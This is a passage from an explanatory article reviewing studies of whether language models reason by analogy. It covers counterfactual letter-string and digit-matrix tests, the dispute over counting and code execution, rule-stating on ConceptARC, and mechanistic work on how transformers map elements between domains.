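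People's advantage over GPT-4 in unfamiliar alphabets held mainly for problems that people found easy. When the second string differed from the first in three further ways, people were right 26% of the time and GPT-4 20%, and the alphabet had little effect on either score.

### Moved blanks and retold stories

Lewis and Mitchell also returned to two other tests from the 2023 study. One was the digit matrix, a three-by-three grid with a missing entry that the solver has to find. If the rows are "2 3 4", "3 4 5" and "4 5 _", the answer is 6. The blank was always at the bottom right in the original problems. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

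| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Replacing digits with symbols hardly affected the models' accuracy, so the models did not depend on familiar digits. The symbol version left out problems like the one above because symbols have no natural order. Moving the blank lowered the models' accuracy by about 33 percentage points, although GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid.

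When the blank comes last, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. The heads that Yang and colleagues found also predict the role of the next token. A model with similar heads could represent the relations in a grid and still have trouble using them to fill a gap in the middle. This is only one possible explanation, because Lewis and Mitchell did not look inside the models. If it is correct, the models failed because they could not use the relations at that position, not because they did not represent them.

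The third test used 18 stories that Gentner and her colleagues had written for people. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver must choose which of two stories about a girl and some records is the better analogy. In the first, she suspects the records are bad and wants to check, but cannot afford them and is disappointed. In the second, she wants the records, cannot afford them and then decides they are probably boring. The two stories share most of their events, but the low opinion comes before the disappointment only in the first, as it does in the mule's story.

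GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. If order made no difference, all five of GPT-4's errors would fall in the same order by chance about one time in 16. But the gap was similar in the 2023 data, with 16 correct in one order and 11 in the other.

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right answer often matched the first story sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the right answers to remove this likeness, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. Both GPT-4 and people had apparently made some use of the wording. GPT-4's accuracy fell more, but 18 stories are too few to show that it was more sensitive to the wording than people were.

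### Whether the puzzle requires counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet adds a demand unrelated to analogy. They said the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, which requires counting, and language models count badly. The failures would then reflect difficulty with counting rather than an inability to draw analogies.

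To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. They did not mention positions or tell it to use code, but it usually wrote a short program to look up each letter's position. For the shuffled problem above, this turns "b f z t → b f z n" into "6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10". The string "p d i c" becomes "21 22 23 24", so the answer is "21 22 23 25", or "p d i s".

When it could use code, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the 196 people in the study. Judging from its error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems when letters moved by one place and 30 of 60 when they moved by two. Without code, it did significantly worse than people. GPT-4 got nearly the same results with a new shuffled alphabet, so it had probably not memorized the published problems.

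However, part of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning rather than from counting. The researchers told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first.

GPT-4's success also depended on the kind of problem. When letters moved by one place, it always gave the right next letter and extended sequences correctly, but it repaired none of the ten sequences with a wrong letter and sorted only three of ten correctly. Some of these errors followed a different but consistent rule. In one problem, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", which fits two rules: put the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet, or swap the second and fourth letters. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". Webb and colleagues classed 46% of GPT-4's errors as following valid alternative rules such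 as the swap, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that the task was not meant to test counting. A solver can see that "s" comes after "c" in a reordered alphabet without knowing that "c" is the 24th letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles so that the puzzles would test general ideas such as "next" and "previous".

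Their own checks support this answer for the one-place problems. When they asked GPT-4 directly which letter came next in an altered alphabet, it was right every time. A model that can name the letter after "c" does not need to count to 24. The counting explanation is more plausible when letters move by two places, and GPT-4 without code did find those problems harder. The checks did not test whether GPT-4 could notice for itself that "n" was the letter after "t" and that this mattered. But the puzzle is supposed to test whether a model can notice a relation and apply it to new elements.

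Running code also changes the task by turning the letters into numbers. The problem becomes "6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10", which a model could complete from its experience of ordinary number sequences. GPT-4 deserves some credit for recognizing that each letter's position mattered, and people also translate unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. But the result does not show that the network could apply "next" to an order it had just been given. The answers without code are more relevant to that question, and they were poor.

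Neither side tested models trained to write out long intermediate steps. Lewis and Mitchell left those models for later work. The results from both sides therefore support conclusions only about the GPT models of 2022 to 2024 answering simple prompts.

### Stated rules in grid puzzles

Models trained to write out their steps have done well on a related test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 Chollet reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a partly secret test set within a fixed cost limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. This success raised the question of whether a correct grid means that the model found the intended rule.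 OpenAI has since replaced o3, but the question also applies to later models.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues tested this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler grid puzzles based on concepts such as "inside" and "same". They asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. Some models were as accurate as people when the grids were presented as text, but even the best models stated rules that captured the intended concept far less often than people's rules did. Many of the models' rules relied on surface features that happened to give the right answer.

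Suppose the smaller of two shapes disappears in every example and is always blue. The rule "remove the blue shape" then gives the right grid until a puzzle contains a small red shape and a large blue one. Until then, counting correct grids would not show whether the model used size or color, but the rule it states might.

When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but they often output the intended rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract when the grids were text and understated it when they were images. The rules they output are also imperfect evidence, because a model's description of its own method can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds numbers was.

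### Two domains with the same relations

Minegishi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two artificial domains to find what inside the models produces analogies. Each element of the first domain has one counterpart in the second. Each ordered pair of elements within a domain has a randomly drawn label that stands for their relation, and the corresponding pair in the other domain has the same label.

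The networks learned three kinds of fact. In the table, familiar names stand in for arbitrary tokens, and r₁₇ and r₄₂ are relation labels. The token f means "the counterpart of".

| Kind of fact | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | planet, r₁₇ | sun |
| Two relations combined | planet, r₁₇, r₄₂ | comet |
| Analogy | sun, f | nucleus |

If the label from electron to nucleus is also r₁₇, a network can infer that the planet's counterpart is the electron, even if "planet, f, electron" never appeared in training. The researchers withheld a tenth of the combined facts and a tenth of the analogies to test whether the networks could infer them.

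A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head first memorized the training facts, then learned to combine relations in new ways, and only later learned to find the missing counterparts. The delay before this last stage was longer for larger domains.

Analogy was also much easier to disrupt than combination. The standard setting used 10,000 relation labels. With 1,000, analogy appeared and then faded as training continued, and with 100 it never appeared. It also failed when the researchers withheld 90% of the analogies or removed many of the single facts.

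Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks a network's weights during training, helped the network find counterparts sooner when mild but prevented it from finding them when strong (a coefficient of 1.0). The network could still combine relations under the strong penalty, so a tester who sees a network combine facts correctly cannot assume that it will also draw analogies from them. Larger networks were not reliably better at drawing analogies, although deeper ones did well once the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

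With ten elements in each domain, a tenth of the analogies is only one fact, and the main results average only three training runs. But the networks also learned to find missing counterparts when each domain had 50 elements, so the finding does not depend on one pair that happened to work.

### A mapping by vector addition

The networks seem to find a counterpart by adding two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. After training, the embeddings approximately satisfied

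counterpart ≈ element + f

The attention head brings the element's embedding to the position of f, and the network adds the two.

A simplified case shows why this can work for a pair that training left out. Suppose the network handles relation labels by addition too. It then learns that

planet + r₁₇ = sun

electron + r₁₇ = nucleus

Subtracting the first line from the second gives electron − planet = nucleus − sun. Training on "sun, f, nucleus" sets f to nucleus − sun, so planet + f equals electron, even though the network was never trained on that pair. For example, if each embedding has two numbers, the planet could be at (0, 0), the sun at (1, 2), the electron at (3, 0) and the nucleus at (4, 2). Then r₁₇ is (1, 2) in both domains, and adding f, which is (3, 0), moves the planet to the electron and the sun to the nucleus.

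This picture also suggests why too few labels cause problems. Ten elements form 90 ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels, nearly every pair in a domain has its own label, but with 100, many pairs share one. A single list of numbers for r₁₇ would then have to lead from the planet to the sun and also between two quite different elements. In a related explanation, Minegishi and colleagues say that the network needs varied relations to tell the elements' roles apart.

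This failure suggests that the model was not using the simpler method of matching elements by the labels they appear with. Even with 100 labels, an element shares all nine of its outgoing labels with its counterpart and, on average, fewer than one with any other element of the counterpart's domain, so a system that counted shared labels should still have succeeded.

Minegishi and colleagues measured alignment as the sum of squared distances between counterparts, which they call Dirichlet energy:

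E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the embedding of element i, and A_ij is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy fell substantially before the network began to find missing counterparts, which fits the idea that alignment comes first.

The energy is an imperfect guide to shared structure, however. In the example above, the squared distance between each element and its counterpart is 9, although the two shapes match perfectly. If every embedding moved to the same point, the energy would be zero and no structure would remain. Because the energy compares only counterparts, it cannot show whether they moved closer together than other pairs did. In a second, more informative measurement, the difference between an element and its counterpart pointed increasingly in the direction of f as the network improved, as vector addition requires.

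Both measurements are correlational, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack strong causal tests. One such test would be to add the difference "sun − planet" to the planet's activations just before the network adds f. If the account is right, the answer should change from "electron" to "nucleus".

### New domains inside a prompt

The small networks learned their mapping over many training steps, whereas a person who meets a new analogy has to find the mapping on the spot. Minegishi and colleagues therefore also tested whether pretrained models could map two domains described only in a prompt. In the first domain of their main prompt, element 1 has relation a to element 2 and relation b to element 3. In the second, element 6 has relation a to element 4 and relation b to element 7. Given that 1 corresponds to 6, the model has to name the counterpart of 3, which is 7.

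Google's Gemma 2 2B gave 7 a probability of 0.74. In its later layers, the activations for counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. Similar patterns appeared in Gemma 2 9B and Llama models, and in a set of analogies in ordinary language.

The success depended heavily on the prompt's notation. With different symbols for the relations and the mapping, the probability of 7 fell to 0.27. Without the markers around the element numbers, it was 0.09. In both cases the model favoured 6, the counterpart it had just read for element 1. The relations were the same in all three prompts, so a mapping based on relations alone should have given the same answer. The researchers suggest that familiar meanings of the symbols interfered and that the markers help the model keep track of the elements. Either could explain the failures. Even so, the successful prompt shows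 only what the model can do under favourable conditions, because the model does not apply the same mapping whenever the relations match.

### Transfer between things that resemble each other

Aligned embeddings can also support analogy, a weaker kind of inference. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) defines it as inferring that two things with some properties in common probably share another. For example, if chairs and sofas are both for resting, and sofas are furniture, then chairs are probably furniture too.

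They proved that training can produce this inference in a simplified transformer. Learning that chairs and sofas have the same use makes their internal representations nearly identical. Whatever the network then learns about sofas also affects chairs. Suppose v is a representation of length 1 and a later layer computes the score for "furniture" as w · v. A training step on sofas adds η v_sofa to w, where η is the step size, so the score for chairs rises by

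η (v_sofa · v_chair)

The product in brackets measures the similarity of the two representations. If it is 0.95, chairs gain 95% as much as sofas, and if it is 0, they gain nothing.

The order of training should therefore matter. A network that learns that sofas are furniture should infer that chairs are too, but only if it has already learned that chairs and sofas share a use. The table shows how often models made this inference. GPT-2 was trained from scratch on artificial facts, while the other models were already pretrained and learned facts in ordinary language.

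| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 84% | 75% | 34% |

In the proof, the second phase of training cannot change the layer that aligns the representations, so the failure in the last column partly results from this restriction. GPT-2 had no such restriction and still failed, which makes the result more convincing. The pretrained models had presumably learned that chairs are furniture before the experiment, which may be why their scores in the last column are well above zero.

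Xu and colleagues treat two-step facts in the same way. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a network can infer that A leads to C once A and B have similar representations. In their simplified setting, this works only if training includes sentences that link B to itself, much like the identity sentences that Ma and colleagues used to counter the reversal curse. Such sentences are not always necessary, because Wang and colleagues' transformers learned to combine facts without them. But those transformers saw many examples of combined facts in training, while Xu and colleagues' networks saw only single facts.

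Xu and colleagues say that their definition is consistent with Gentner's account and that it covers "A is to B as C is to D" if one treats each pair as a single object. But their experiments involve individual things that share a property. Gentner would call many such matches mere appearance, like the one between the sun and a sunflower. The mechanism cannot distinguish a shared property that matters from one that does not, unless training has already given the relevant properties more weight. It explains how a network can generalize by similarity, which is useful and often correct, but not how the network finds counterparts that have no property in common.

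### Applying a relation to a new pair

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested the pretrained models Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. For each model, they kept only problems for which it could recall both facts, and dropped those it could solve without the complete first pair, for example by naming the author whenever "*1984*" appeared.

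They then prevented the last position in the prompt from using information from earlier positions. Blocking access to "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer, while blocking access to "*Persuasion*" had little effect. By those layers, the position of "Jane Austen" may already have contained the information the model needed from the first pair.

To find out what the activations contained, the researchers inserted them into a second prompt that had the model describe them in words. The model described the things themselves about equally well whether or not it had solved the analogy, but it gave the correct relation, such as "author of", much more often when it had. This evidence is weakened because the second prompt also named the other member of the pair. From "*Persuasion*" and activations for Jane Austen, the model could infer "author of" while processing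 the second prompt, even if the activations did not contain the relation.

When the researchers replaced the first pair in failed problems with one from a solved problem, 32% to 38% of the wrong answers became right. For the remaining problems, they copied activations from the second item ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%. That last figure is probably too high, since it comes from whichever combination of layers worked best. These results show that the information a model needed was sometimes present but did not reach where the model could use it.

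George Orwell's name was not in the copied activations, so the procedure did more than copy the answer. But it might have copied only the idea of a writer, which together with "*1984*" is enough to suggest Orwell. A relation with a direction would be a stricter test. The answer to "Plato is to Socrates as Aristotle is to" is Aristotle's teacher, Plato, while the answer to "Socrates is to Plato as Aristotle is to" is one of his students, such as Theophrastus. All of them are philosophers, so only the relation can determine the answer.

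Lee and colleagues also examined story analogies, in which the models chose between a story with the same structure as the original and one with similar nouns. A probe on Qwen2.5 14B's activations told the two kinds of story apart with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. However, the wrong stories had more nouns in common with the original, so the probe may have relied on that difference rather than on the analogy.

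A second measure avoids this problem. The researchers counted pairs of tokens in two stories that were each other's closest match in the model's internal representations. If the model matched words by their ordinary meaning, the misleading story, which had similar nouns, should have had more such pairs. Instead, the analogous story had more when the model chose correctly. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the misleading story usually had the stronger match. The researchers did not change these matches to test whether the model's answer would change, so the matches could be a by-product of whatever led the model to its choice.

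In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson looked for activations that represent a concept in the same way whatever form the question takes. For verbal concepts such as "opposite", a small group of attention heads produced such activations, and adding them to a model could steer its answers. A model could still give a wrong answer when it represented the concept correctly. For "previous" and "next", which are relations used in letter-string analogies, the researchers found no such consistent representation. If models represent "next" differently in each familiar sequence, we would expect them to know what follows "c" in the alphabet but to have trouble applying the relation to a shuffled alphabet. The researchers searched only for linear representations, however, so they could have missed a more complicated one.

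### Stored mappings and new ones

In the small networks of Minegishi and colleagues, aligned embeddings seem to be both a mapping between relations and a learned similarity between things. The tokens started with random embeddings, so a planet was no more like an electron than like anything else. They became similar because training gave them the same relations to other elements, and this similarity then led the networks to counterparts they had never been shown. If the measurements reflect what the answers depend on, this is structure in the sense used here.

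But the network stores one fixed alignment between two domains that it was trained on at length. Drawing an analogy usually means mapping domains the reasoner has not compared before, and the evidence that models do this is less complete. For verbal analogies, the best evidence comes from experiments in which Yang and colleagues swapped activations.

A seating plan could test whether a model works out an analogy from relations or relies on a stored similarity. Suppose that Ben sits to the left of Ann at a round table, Cy to the left of Ben, and Ann to the left of Cy. At a second table, Yan sits to the left of Xia, Zoe to the left of Yan, and Xia to the left of Zoe. Everyone has one neighbour on each side, so Ben resembles Xia, Yan and Zoe equally. If Ann corresponds to Yan in the prompt, Ben must correspond to Zoe. If Ann corresponds to Zoe instead, Ben must correspond to Xia. A model that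 relies on a fixed similarity between people would give the same answer for Ben in both cases, while one that maps the relations would change its answer.
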